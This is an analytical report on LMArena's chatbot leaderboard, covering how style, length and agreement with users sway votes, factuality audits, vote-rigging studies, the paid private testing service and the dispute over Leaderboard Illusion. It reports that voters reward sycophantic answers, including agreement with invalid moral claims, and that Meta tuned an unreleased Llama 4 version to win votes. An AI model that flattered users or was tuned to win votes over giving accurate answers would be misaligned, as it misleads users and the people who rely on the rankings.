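In November 2025, LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories* compared a ranking based only on votes on prompts that looked expert-level with GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark in which experts judge models' work on professional tasks. Both rankings put Claude Opus 4.1 first, Grok 4 fourth and GPT-4o last among the five models they shared. They differed only in the order of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. Gemini led by four points on Arena, well within the confidence intervals.

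The agreement is weaker than it looks. Arena had ranked two versions of Claude Opus 4.1 and did not know which one OpenAI had tested. With the version that reasons at length before answering, the two rankings agree on nine of the ten possible pairs of models, and with the other version they agree on seven. Five models are too few to support a firm conclusion either way.

Rankings made by AI judges agree only moderately with Arena's. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) ranked models by comparing each one's answers with those of a fixed reference model. Across twelve reference models, Kendall's tau between the resulting ranking and Arena's was between 0.43 and 0.54, which means the two rankings put 71% to 77% of pairs of models in the same order, where chance would give 50%. It isn't clear which ranking is wrong when they disagree. Arena reported in September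 2026 that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than humans do.

### Length, formatting and tone

Style control lowered the small models that had ranked surprisingly high. It also substantially raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang reported in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. On hard prompts, Claude tied for first with a version of ChatGPT, and Llama climbed to third.

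In 2025 Arena extended the method to emojis and tone, using an AI model to label each answer's tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, perhaps because some users ask a chatbot to insult them. Controlling for all of this raised Claude 3.7 and lowered Grok-3 and the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tested on the site but not released.

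Style also affects votes outside Arena. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analyzed 137,293 decisive votes from Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government. They estimated each feature's effect while holding constant the model and the other measured features. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning, enough to turn an even contest into about 53 to 47. Greater length raised the odds by 8% and a more varied vocabulary by 17%.

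These effects are small in any one battle, but they add up across a ranking. The full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, and adjusting for formatting alone dropped one Mistral model from 3rd to 24th. But Zilinskas and colleagues found no good evidence that the adjusted rankings were closer to outside benchmarks, so a ranking without style effects is not necessarily a better measure of ability. They recommend publishing both versions, which seems right because clear formatting is part of a good answer for many readers, and a model that ranks highly in both is a safer choice than one whose rank depends on its formatting.

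### Agreeing with the user

A model may also win votes by telling users that they are right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026), a study from Meta, used an AI grader to rate how far each answer agreed with the user's claims in 12,759 examples from Chatbot Arena. The preferred answer was more agreeable than the other in 28.4% of cases, less agreeable in 19.8%, and equally agreeable in the rest. When the answers differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time.

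Much of this is harmless because users are often right. When the user made a valid factual claim, the more agreeable answer's win rate was 14 percentage points higher than its loss rate. But the gap was 23 points when the user made a moral or interpersonal claim that the grader considered invalid. The gap also grew from 8 points for the least consequential claims to 16 for the most consequential.

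People do not seem to reward agreement everywhere. In Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries designed to study diverse values, the gap for invalid moral claims was slightly negative. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the difference may come partly from what the annotators were asked to do, since an Arena voter just picks a favorite. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) also found that arena votes, unlike two other sets of human judgments, did not appear to favor polite answers. The votes also did little to encourage answers that were less harmful or that raised ethical considerations.

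Experiments with deliberately flattering chatbots have had mixed results on whether people prefer them. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants slightly disliked a chatbot that was more sycophantic than an ordinary one.

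Both results could be right if people like some agreement and today's models already agree with them about as much as they want. A lab would then gain little on Arena by making its model more flattering, but might lose votes by making it less flattering.

### Whether voters notice errors

The best evidence on accuracy comes from an audit that Arena itself published in July 2026. It covered more than 2 million factual claims from about 130,000 text battles and 40,000 search battles. AI agents searched the web and estimated how likely each claim was to be true. They judged 87% of claims in text battles and 89% in search battles to be correct.

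When Arena compared models' accuracy with their scores from votes, it found only a weak positive correlation and called the two "largely orthogonal", meaning that one does little to predict the other. The result compares whole models, so it doesn't show how often voters chose the less accurate answer in a battle, which would be a more direct test. The correlation is also weak partly because a model can be perfectly accurate while declining to say anything useful, and voters have good reason to reject such answers.

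Arena now offers a ranking that combines votes with factuality, which has a weight of 25%. For each audited battle, Arena converts the difference in the two answers' average accuracy into a result between a loss and a win, then fits these results together with the votes. An answer with no checkable claims ties with a truthful one and beats a false one, so an evasive answer can lose only on votes. As the weight on factuality increases, OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models rise or stay level, while Claude and Gemini models fall or stay level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 drop sharply.

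According to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), this version is off by default, and users cannot change the 25%. Arena argues that its fact-checking is more pedantic than most people would want. But the default ranking still gives no direct credit for accuracy, even though Arena has found that votes are a poor measure of it.

People punish some mistakes they can see. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), human judges compared answers to research questions, and a mismatch between an answer's in-text citations and its reference list lowered the answer's estimated win rate by about 10 percentage points. Readers can spot such a mismatch just by reading carefully, but a false claim about tax law or a drug dose may look just like a true one.

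### Surge AI's 500 votes

In early 2026 Surge AI published a much harsher assessment, disagreeing with 52% of the 500 Arena votes it examined. In one example, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, though their areas are about 64 and 117 square inches. Surge argued that voters skim for two seconds and reward length, bold text and emojis over accuracy.

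Surge sells competing services and could gain customers if labs stopped trusting Arena. Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model* describes Surge as a company whose public benchmarks help it sell research, data or evaluation products. The cake-pan answer is wrong regardless of Surge's interests, but the 52% is hard to interpret because Surge did not explain how it picked the votes, who judged them again or how it treated ties.

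Ties could make a large difference. *BrowserArena* (2025), a study of agents that browse the web, asked new judges to reconsider 25 tasks. Their majority verdict matched the original vote on only 63% of the tasks, but on all of them once the researchers removed ties and made the judges pick a winner. If Surge counted a tie as a disagreement whenever its own judges preferred one answer, the 52% figure would be much less surprising.

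If Surge counted only clear winners, the votes matched its judgment about as often as coin tosses would. Random voting could not produce the large, consistent gaps between strong and weak models on Arena, though voters who shared a taste for confident, heavily formatted answers might. *Search Arena* (2025), which studied votes on models that search the web, notes that only the user who wrote a prompt knows what they meant by it. An outsider can safely overrule a vote about cake pans, but probably not one about which birthday poem is better.

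Surge gave no timing data for its two-second claim, but some voters are certainly hasty. *RSI Arena* (2026) describes a small arena that ran for four days at a research conference and online, and counted only votes from people who had had time to read both answers. Of 1,685 votes, 394 (23%) failed its checks. Hasty votes are a manageable problem if they are random, because they mainly shrink the gaps between models and add noise. But collecting more votes does not fix a mistake that most voters make in the same direction.

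Arena excludes people whose votes look arbitrary and limits repeated prompts, so Surge was wrong to say that it has no quality control. But neither filter checks whether the winning answer was true. Arena does not appear to have replied to Surge directly, but about half a year later it launched a factuality ranking that addresses much the same complaint.

### Who votes, and on what

Arena's voters chose to visit a free AI website and may differ from a model's eventual users. English accounted for 77% of conversations in the data that Chiang and colleagues described in early 2024. By mid-2025, Arena put the share at slightly more than half, with over 100 languages represented. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) found pairs of models in Arena's 2025 data whose ranking order depended on the language of the votes.

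Arena also sorts prompts by occupational field. As of November 2025, about 28% were about software, 25% writing and language, and 17% science, with some prompts in more than one field. Claude models led in software and mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in writing and science, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 scored highly in medicine. A hospital that chose a model by its overall rank would rely mostly on votes about other subjects.

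Even the medical ranking might be misleading, because the categories are based on the prompt, not the voter's job. A question about a rash counts as medical whether a doctor or a worried parent asks it. GPT-4o's strength in the medical ranking is somewhat suspect because the model also lost the most points when LMArena moved from hard prompts to expert ones.

The expert category has a similar limitation. An AI model selects the prompts it judges to reflect expert-level reasoning, about 5.5% of the total, but nobody checks the users' credentials. Votes on these prompts separate the best models more clearly. In samples with equal numbers of votes, the top 30 models' scores spanned 56 points on all prompts, 66 on hard prompts and 84 on expert prompts.

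Two models can score about the same overall but very differently on expert prompts. Arena's *Studying the Frontier*, using data from December 2025, gave Claude Opus 4.5 a general score of 1,460 and Grok 4.1 1,465. On expert prompts, Claude led by 1,545 to 1,440, a gap that implies winning about 65% of battles. Arena attributes the wider gap to experts' higher standards, but harder questions might equally expose differences that any voter can see. A wider gap also doesn't prove that the votes are more accurate. The expert ranking is still probably the better guide for technical work, though its leader's score in November 2025 had an interval of 26 points either way.

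### Organized false voting

Arena also has to guard against people who vote dishonestly to move a model up or down. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) used an offline simulation of Chatbot Arena to estimate that roughly a thousand false votes could change the ranking if the site had no bot protection or other defenses. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found that filtering out suspicious votes reduced the effect but did not remove it, and in some tests the favored model still gained more than six places.

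The first team worked with the site's developers on countermeasures. The site already had bot protection, limits on how quickly people could vote and a system for detecting malicious users. The developers were adding user logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from bots. The researchers concluded that the defenses made an attack substantially more expensive.

Both studies are about what an attacker could do, and neither is evidence that anyone has done it. Today's leaderboard has far more votes than the one in the studies, so changing an established model's rank should take more effort, but a high rank is also worth more to a lab now. Outsiders would struggle to detect a successful attack from the partial, anonymous data that Arena publishes.

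## What customers pay for

Outsiders see only part of Arena's data, but customers of AI Evaluations can buy much more detail about how people judged their models, including unreleased ones.

### From order to report

Arena does not appear to have published a price list or sample report, but its announcements and testing rules show roughly how an order works. A lab gives Arena access to one or more models, and Arena enters them in battles, using codenames for any that are unreleased. Users vote on these models as they would on any others. Once there are enough votes, Arena calculates the scores and sends the customer the results.

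When LMArena launched the service, it promised in-depth evaluations, representative samples of the feedback and agreed delivery dates. The samples let a customer check the scores against what users asked and which answers they preferred. The dates matter because a lab has little use for results that arrive after it has chosen which version to launch. According to TBPN Digest's *LM Arena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation to become the neutral benchmark* (2026), customers also get separate results for areas such as math, coding, following instructions and longer conversations. The company compares this breakdown to a full body scan.

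Less is public about what other businesses buy. Sacra reports that these businesses can test models on the tasks they need them for. TBPN Digest reported that in January 2026 Arena was also planning to show companies how their own users behave and which models suit them.

### Choosing between two versions

Suppose a lab has trained two versions of an assistant and can release only one. Plain is the standard version, and Coder has had extra training on programming. The lab sends both to Arena, which gives each its own codename. Arena's rules require at least one public model in every battle, so Arena never matches Plain against Coder. The lab can only compare them by how each does against public models.

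This means small differences take many votes to detect. With 1,000 votes on each version, the minimum for a score, the 95% interval for the gap between them would be about 30 points either way. This estimate ignores ties and assumes evenly matched opponents whose scores are already well known. If the same 2,000 votes had come from battles between Plain and Coder, the interval would be 15 points either way. To detect a gap of 10 points, which means winning 51.4% of battles, the lab would need about 9,300 votes on each version.

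Customers pay by volume, so a lab that wants to tell two very similar versions of a model apart has to spend a lot more than a lab that only wants to rule out a bad version.

Suppose the lab buys the 9,300 votes for each version, and Coder leads by 15 points overall. On software prompts it leads by 40 points. If these are about 28% of the total, as they were on Arena in November 2025, the interval is ±19 points, so the lead is probably real. In longer conversations Coder trails by 20 points. If those make up 15% of the votes, the interval is ±26 points, so the deficit could be due to chance.

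The samples can show the lab what to fix, even though the score alone was inconclusive. For example, the lab might read the long conversations that Coder lost and find that it kept forgetting earlier instructions. The lab should be more careful with a surprising result in a single category. If a report covered 20 categories and the two versions were equally good, about one category would still show a gap outside its 95% interval by chance.

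The lab could not learn from the votes whether Coder is too slow. Arena evens out the speed of the two answers in a battle, because a faster model might otherwise win votes for its speed. The lab would have to weigh any delay itself.

Angelopoulos has compared Arena's service to the automated tests that software teams run on every change to their code. Those tests catch changes that fix one feature but break another. Training can likewise improve a model in one area and make it worse in another, as with Coder's long conversations. A lab that tested every new version on Arena would notice such a problem before launch, and would also become a much bigger customer. But a software test usually passes or fails within minutes and costs almost nothing to repeat, while a test on Arena needs thousands of human votes and gives an estimate with a margin of error.

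### What is free

Arena says it evaluates models staged for public release for free and sells the analysis that helps developers improve them. In an interview, Latent Space's *[State of Evals] LMArena's $1.7B Vision*, Angelopoulos said that labs can't pay to put a model on the public leaderboard or to take one off. In the example, the lab would pay for the detailed comparison of Plain and Coder. If it then released Coder, Arena would publish the model's score for free.

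Arena has not published where free private testing ends and paid testing begins. Under its policy, any lab that tests an unreleased model receives the results and some conversation data, and the policy does not mention a fee. Paying customers presumably get more votes, more detailed results and a guaranteed date. Arena has promised flexible pricing for nonprofits and for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

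The public leaderboard helps attract the users whose votes Arena sells. Arena would have no paid service without those users, so Angelopoulos understated the leaderboard's value to the company when he described it as a charity.

### The rules for unreleased models

Arena updated its testing policy on 30 April 2026 and has since published a slightly stricter version. Any lab may test an unreleased model, meaning one that people can't download or use through a public service or API (a connection that lets other software use the model), and may test several versions at once. Arena said in *Our Response*, a 2025 reply to critics, that any developer could submit as many versions as it liked, as long as there was capacity.

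Arena seems to have enough votes for small tests. LMArena's *Series A* reports 50 million votes and more than 400 new model evaluations between May 2025 and January 2026. At the minimum of 1,000 votes each, 400 evaluations would need less than 1% of those votes. Tests that measure small differences or use less popular features, such as video, could run short of votes much sooner.

Even if unreleased models appeared in as many battles as the rules allow, public models would still write at least 60% of the answers.

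A private test runs until the model's score settles or the lab withdraws the model. Arena then gives the lab the results and removes the model from the site. If the lab later releases that version, Arena can add the score to the leaderboard under the model's official name, marked as preliminary at first. Scores for versions the lab abandons stay private. Labs have less control over tests of public models, because Arena will not pause or cancel a test once it has begun and publishes even low scores.

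A lab can also get a model onto the leaderboard shortly before its general release. To do so, it must let Arena's users chat with the model directly, commit publicly to releasing it within two weeks of the score, and confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the score until it can test the released model. These rules address the problem with Llama 4, when users voted on a version of Maverick that Meta did not release.

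The newer policy limits the leaderboard to foundation models from their own developers that are available worldwide. It also drops a sentence in the April version that let labs choose a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. A lab could use these instructions to make answers friendlier or shorter for Arena's voters. Arena has not added a ban, so labs may still be able to do this.

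### What labs see and what everyone sees

The rules on data have changed more than the rules on testing. In 2024, LMSYS gave labs up to 20% of the votes from a private test and withheld the rest to reduce the risk that developers would tune their models to the test (LMSYS, 2024). It also promised that any data it gave a lab would later become public, so the lab's advantage would be temporary.

In its mid-2025 *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena kept the 20% limit for labs but promised to release much more data to the public. Starting in July 2025, it would release every vote behind the leaderboard, with the model names, so that anyone could reproduce the ranking. It would publish prompts and answers only if users had agreed. The policy no longer includes either percentage.

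| Rule | May 2024 | Mid-2025 | Current policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for a lab after a private test | up to 20% of votes | up to 20% of votes | conversation data, no stated limit |
| Data for the public | 20% of votes, with prompts and answers | all leaderboard votes, some prompts and answers | "portions" of the data |
| Several unreleased versions | not mentioned | allowed | allowed |
| Votes needed for a score | enough to settle | enough to settle | at least 1,000 |
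| Battles between public models only | no stated minimum | no stated minimum | at least 20% |
| How long a listed model must stay available | two weeks | two weeks | 30 days |

The current policy therefore lets Arena give labs conversations it never publishes. Labs may or may not now receive more than 20%, since the share may depend on what each one orders, but outsiders can no longer work out the most a lab could have seen.

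The amount of public data also looks small. In its Series A post, LMArena reported releasing 145,000 battles since May 2025, or about 0.3% of the votes it collected in that time. A 20% share would have been 10 million. The count may leave out votes released without their conversations, so the true share could be higher. Full conversations are harder to publish safely than votes because people put private details in their prompts.

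### What users give and receive

Besides users' prompts and votes, Arena collects less obvious signals. Its *Privacy Policy* covers, for example, whether someone highlighted or copied an answer. This data could be valuable because most conversations end without a vote, and a person who copies a paragraph probably found it useful.

Agents can produce much more sensitive records. Arena's Connectors let people use Gmail, Google Drive, Calendar and other services in its Agent Mode. If someone asks an agent to find a free afternoon and reply to a client, the record could include the client's email and the user's appointments.

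Under Arena's *Terms of Use Agreement*, updated in March 2026, users own what they write and the answers they receive. But they give Arena a permanent and irrevocable license to copy, change, publish and make money from this content, subject to any account settings. Arena may pass the license on to others. The terms also treat material from linked accounts as the user's content, so the license appears to extend to emails that an agent reads. Gmail users have some extra protection, since Arena promises to follow Google's limits on how other companies use data from Google services.

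The terms also forbid users from sharing personal information, such as financial or medical details. This rule is hard to follow with Connectors, because almost every inbox contains personal information. Even a person who asks about their own test results may be breaking the rule.

Arena reserves the right to share users' content and other personal information with the developers of the models on its site, who may use it to improve their products. In its FAQ, Arena promises to de-identify conversations before it publishes them or gives them to a lab for this purpose. The two statements are compatible if the first also covers live prompts, which have to reach a model before it can answer. De-identification software can remove a name or a phone number, but it may leave in a description of an unusual job or illness that identifies the person just as well.

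In return for their votes, users get free access to leading models and sometimes a first look at unreleased ones. Arena does not pay them, because it thinks payment would attract people who care more about the money than the answers. It also bans users from accepting payment from anyone else for their votes. At the start, however, its founders handed out Amazon gift cards on campus to get the first votes, according to TBPN Digest. The site later fell to around 30 daily users before it began to grow. As of January 2026, the company was looking for ways to reward voters without distorting the rankings, but had not introduced any.

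### What the answers cost

Arena's main cost is inference, the computing a trained model uses to produce answers. Angelopoulos told Latent Space that most of the $100 million seed round would pay for inference for tens of millions of free conversations a month. Summify's *[State of Evals] LMArena's $1.7B Vision*, an automated summary of the same interview, adds that Arena pays for these answers itself, with the discounts that large business customers normally get.

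In 2024, LMSYS relied entirely on donated money, cloud computing and API credits. Arena now buys model responses from many of the labs that buy its evaluations, so part of its revenue goes back to its customers.

The cost of a single order is difficult to estimate. Testing Plain and Coder took 18,600 votes. The site averages one vote for every eight or nine conversations, so Arena would host about 160,000 conversations to collect that many votes. The order itself costs Arena less than that total suggests, because many of those conversations would be direct chats, which do not ask for a vote, and votes from a battle also help to rate the public model in it.

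### Max, the model router

Arena has also built its own product, Max, a router that passes each prompt to whichever model seems most likely to answer it well. Arena trained Max on more than 5 million of its votes and tested it in battles under the codename theta-hat. Max scored 1,500 points, the highest on the overall leaderboard at the time, according to Arena's *Introducing Max*. A faster version scored 1,495 and started its answers more than 16 seconds sooner than the next-best model.

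Speed may be the bigger benefit. Arena's *Multimodal Max* extended the router, Max, to images, search and web design. On questions about images, Max beat the best single model by only three points but was more than 20 seconds faster. It sent 62% of those prompts to one OpenAI model and the rest to other models.

Max probably accounts for little of the $100 million, which The Next Web attributes to AI Evaluations. Neither announcement mentions a price, and Arena made the faster version the default in its free direct chat. Sacra gives no revenue figure for Arena's API, which routes requests from other companies' apps by quality, cost and speed.

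Max also made Arena a competitor in its own ranking. The newer rule limiting the leaderboard to developers' own foundation models would presumably exclude Max, because it passes prompts to other companies' models.

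## Private tests and the question of neutrality

Arena ranks the same labs that pay it. A lab can buy a private test of a new model, release the model a month later, and compete on the public leaderboard with rivals that may have bought nothing. Private testing was common before Arena had a paid service. For the site's second anniversary in 2025, LMArena counted more than 300 tests of unreleased models and more than 400 public models.

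When LMArena introduced AI Evaluations that September, it promised to use the same method for every model and to rank public models "regardless of any commercial interest". It also promised to reserve a sizable share of its testing for public and open-source models.

The founders made a similar case on TechCrunch's podcast in March 2026. Equity's *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry* (2026) summarizes the interview. In it, they said that money plays no part in the public ranking and that the scores come only from users' votes. They also said Arena has staff who look for bots and biased voters by checking voting patterns and mouse clicks. The summary probably confused customers with investors when it listed OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google among Arena's investors, since none of them is among the investors named for its three funding rounds. If they had invested, that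 would be a second conflict of interest.

Arena also has a commercial reason to be fair. Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns* argues that the business works only if buyers believe that nobody can pay for a place on the leaderboard. A lab would gain little from buying first place if everyone knew it was for sale. This gives Arena a strong reason to avoid favors that outsiders would discover. The reason is weaker for small advantages that outsiders could not detect, so Arena's neutrality depends partly on how much they can check.

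### Meta's two versions of Llama 4

The best-known misleading rank on Arena was Llama 4 Maverick's in April 2025. Users had voted on an unreleased version that Meta had tuned to please human judges. Arena said on 8 April that Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customized model (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model's full name ended in "Experimental", but few readers would have understood from this that they couldn't get the same version.

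Arena published more than 2,000 of the battles so people could read the answers themselves. It also added the public version of Maverick to the site. The Decoder reported that Meta later acknowledged using a specially optimized version, and that the public version did much worse. Both versions came from the same lab and faced the same kind of voters, so the tuning probably explains much of the gap. This makes Llama 4 the best real example of a lab raising its score by training for Arena's voters.

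Arena promised to change its rules and now requires written confirmation before it lists a model early, which should prevent a repeat of the switch. But a lab can still tune a model for Arena's voters, as long as it releases the tuned version.

### Who could test in private

Three weeks after Arena's statement, Singh, Nan and colleagues published a much broader criticism, *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They combined several datasets covering 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 model providers between January 2024 and April 2025.

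Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a Canadian lab whose models Arena ranks, as the paper discloses. They became suspicious when one of Cohere's open models seemed to appear in too few battles. They asked Arena about it in November 2024 and learned that some labs were testing several private versions of their models. Cohere could benefit if people trusted Arena less. At the time of publication, its latest model ranked 19th, The Logic reported, and one of its founders had already questioned whether the test was useful for business customers. But other researchers on the paper came from universities including Princeton, Stanford and MIT, and much of the data came from Arena itself.

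To find private models, the researchers collected about 5,800 battles from January to March 2025 and asked unnamed models who had made them. They attributed 27 private models to Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, 10 to Google and none to academic labs. Including Arena's separate leaderboard for images brought Meta's total to 43. These counts are approximate because the models' answers can be wrong. In its reply, Arena disputed several other claims but not the count of 27 for Meta.

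The paper described an unstated policy that let a few preferred labs test many versions. Arena answered that its policy had been public since March 2024 and applied to every lab. The policy LMSYS (2024) published allowed private tests but did not mention testing several versions at once. Arena added language about multiple versions only after the criticism.

Arena also noted that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. Cohere therefore had access by then, but some of those tests were part of the researchers' own experiment, and Cohere had never tested privately before. In a statement quoted in Live Science's *AI benchmarking platform is helping top companies rig their model performances*, Arena said it had always tried to honor every request. The researchers do not report any refusals. Most likely, only some labs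 knew they could run many tests, which still gave them an advantage.

### The gain from picking the best of many

Suppose a lab submits ten copies of the same model under ten codenames. Chance will give each a slightly different score, and the highest will be, on average, about 1.5 standard errors above the model's true level. If the lab releases that copy and keeps its score, it gains points through selection bias, without improving the model.

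With 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error is about 11 points, ignoring ties. With 3,000 votes it is about 6.

| Identical copies tested | Average luck of the best copy, in standard errors | With 1,000 votes each | With 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.5 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.0 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.2 | 25 points | 14 points |

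A 17-point gain raises a model's chance of beating a previously equal opponent only from 50% to about 52%. But 49 points separated first place from 20th on the November 2026 text leaderboard, so a gain that size could move a model up several places.

*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) calculates how entering copies of a model changes a lab's chance of coming first. If n labs have equally good models and one enters k copies while the others enter one each, that lab's chance is k/(k + n − 1). With ten labs and ten copies, its chance rises from 10% to 53%. The chance is the same if the lab shows only its best copy, provided that copy's original score still counts. The researchers propose that labs rank their own models and that the leaderboard use those rankings to correct the scores, so that a lucky copy would gain much less.

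Arena and its critics disagreed about the size of this bias. Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objected to a simulation in the first version of the paper that showed a gain of about 100 points. The simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen, and that width largely determined the gain. Arena ran its own simulation of identical models, starting from real battles, and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. This is close to the 14 points in the table, which drops to about 12 if about 30% of battles are ties.

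In the revised paper, the researchers simulated battles and found a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 versions, although one of the paper's summaries still gives 100 points for ten. Testing 20 identical models with 1,000 votes each would produce a gain of only about 21 points, so most of the 50 probably came from real differences between the simulated versions. Arena argues that a benchmark is supposed to find the better version. That's reasonable if the version is also better for other users, but Llama 4 shows that it may only be better at winning votes on Arena.

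The researchers also tried this on the real site in March 2025, submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena replied, correctly, that the confidence intervals overlapped. Two identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. But Arena's reply did not address the criticism that a lab could keep the lucky result and move up four places.

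Two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time, so one version was probably better at winning votes. But the paper shows the extremes of the two versions' scores, which may exaggerate the difference.

### Whether the lucky votes still count

Arena said that labs do not choose which score to publish, because only the released model's score appears on the leaderboard. But a lab that has seen ten private scores can choose which model to release, and if that model's score is published with it, the lab has in effect chosen the score.

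Votes cast after the release would remove the bias, because there is no reason to expect a model's luck in private testing to repeat. In 2025 Arena acknowledged that it had been listing models once they had 2,000 votes, including votes from private testing. It planned to mark such scores as provisional until the model had another 2,000 votes, but only when a lab had tested more than ten models in parallel. The "preliminary" label it introduced in September 2025 covers every privately tested model, but Arena no longer says how many new votes a model needs before the label is removed.

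Arena's current policy does not specify whether private votes stay in the calculation afterwards. If they do, the bias shrinks only as new votes dilute them. A model that gained 17 points by luck from 1,000 private votes would still have about 8 extra points after 1,000 new votes, 4 after 3,000 and just under 2 after 9,000. Dropping the private votes would remove the bias immediately.

Arena can exclude earlier votes from a model's score. According to its changelog, on 12 July 2026 it recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards. In the entry, Arena gave no reason and did not present this as a general rule. The bias is largest on launch day, when a lab is most likely to advertise its rank. The "preliminary" label warns readers who visit the leaderboard, but a lab could leave it out of a press release.

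### Who received the data

Testing also gives labs data they can train on. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the data on the site and OpenAI 20.4%. The 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%, and another 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%.

Arena objected that open models made up 40.9% of its official statistics, not 8.8%. The figures differ mostly because Arena counted every model that people can download, while the 8.8% figure covers only models that meet a stricter standard of openness. The paper's two groups of open models add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's number.

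The two sides also broadly agree that some models appeared more often than others. At their peak, individual Google and OpenAI models took part in an estimated 34% of a day's battles, compared with 3.3% for a model from the startup Reka. The 34% is the highest of many daily estimates from a fairly small sample, so chance probably inflated it, just as it inflates the best of ten scores. Arena confirmed that it showed the best models more often to give users a better experience. Weighting can keep this uneven exposure from biasing the scores directly, but the leading labs still receive more data.

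Labs that run their own models see every prompt that Arena sends them. When someone else hosts a lab's model, the lab could ask for only 20% of the data. Private tests give labs more prompts, and Cohere's share rose from 5.9% with one private version to 19.4% with three.

To measure how much this data might help, the researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena. They compared each version's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's users, with GPT-4o as the judge.

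| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, which would equal about 200 points on Arena's scale. The models did not improve on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, so the training seems to have helped with Arena-style prompts but not with general knowledge.

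Arena pointed out that ArenaHard uses fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result is weak evidence of how people would vote. The researchers answer that ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. That correlation is limited support, because two tests can rank ordinary models similarly but differ on a model trained specifically for one of them. The experiment shows that Arena's data can greatly improve a lab's results on this kind of test, but the gain in real votes could be much smaller.

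Some of the advantage may come from repeated prompts. About 7% of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January, or about 9% counting very similar prompts. Most prompts were new, as Arena's own analysis found, but a lab can still use last month's prompts to learn what users are likely to ask next. Because labs can also train for the tastes of Arena's voters, Arena's founders went too far when they argued on Equity that fresh conversations make it impossible for models to overfit, meaning to learn the test instead of the skill.

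### Models that quietly disappeared

The researchers found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. This affected 80% of proprietary models and 88–89% of open ones. So many unannounced retirements made the ranking harder to check.

Retirement can also change the ranking of the models that remain. In one simulation, model B beat model D 90% of the time on one kind of task but only 20% of the time on another. Over 2,000 battles, users gradually moved from the first kind to the second. When D was retired halfway through, B's early wins still counted and it never faced D on the tasks where D was stronger, so B ranked too high. The researchers chose these win rates to show the problem, so the simulation doesn't measure how much retirement affected Arena's real ranking. Arena did not dispute the number of retirements,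 and since June 2025 it has kept a public list of models that no longer appear in battles.

### Proposals to limit tests or release all data

The researchers wanted Arena to publish every private score permanently and to limit each lab to a few private versions at a time, such as three, but Arena did neither.

Publishing every score would stop labs from hiding bad results, but it might also discourage them from testing early versions at all. A milder proposal in the same paper is for labs to disclose how many versions they tested before a launch. Readers could then estimate how much to allow for luck, treating the best of 27 scores with more suspicion than a score from a single test, and labs would not have to reveal embarrassing scores.

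Dominguez-Olmedo argued in May 2025 that limits would not make the competition fair. Labs that already had a lot of data would still have it, those with more public models would keep collecting more, and rich labs could buy similar data elsewhere. He proposed that Arena release all its data so every lab could train on it. Extra data from other sources would then help less and less.

His argument is convincing on fairness between labs, but a complete release would make it easier for every lab to tune its models to Arena's voters. He accepts this, and thinks it would force people to consider how much they should care about the ranking. Publishing all the data would also expose private information in the conversations and give away part of Arena's product, since the company now sells analysis of that data.

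Arena moved towards his proposal in mid-2025, when it promised to release every vote behind the leaderboard, but it later dropped that promise. It has since published the full history of its leaderboards, but with scores rather than individual votes, so nobody can use the data to recalculate the ranking.

### What payment could change

Nobody appears to have published evidence that Arena's paying customers rank higher than they deserve. There is little public evidence against it either, because Arena has not released a list of customers or said when they began to pay. Simply comparing customers' rankings with those of other companies would also be misleading. Google is a customer, and its models led the text leaderboard in November 2026, but it also makes some of the world's strongest models.

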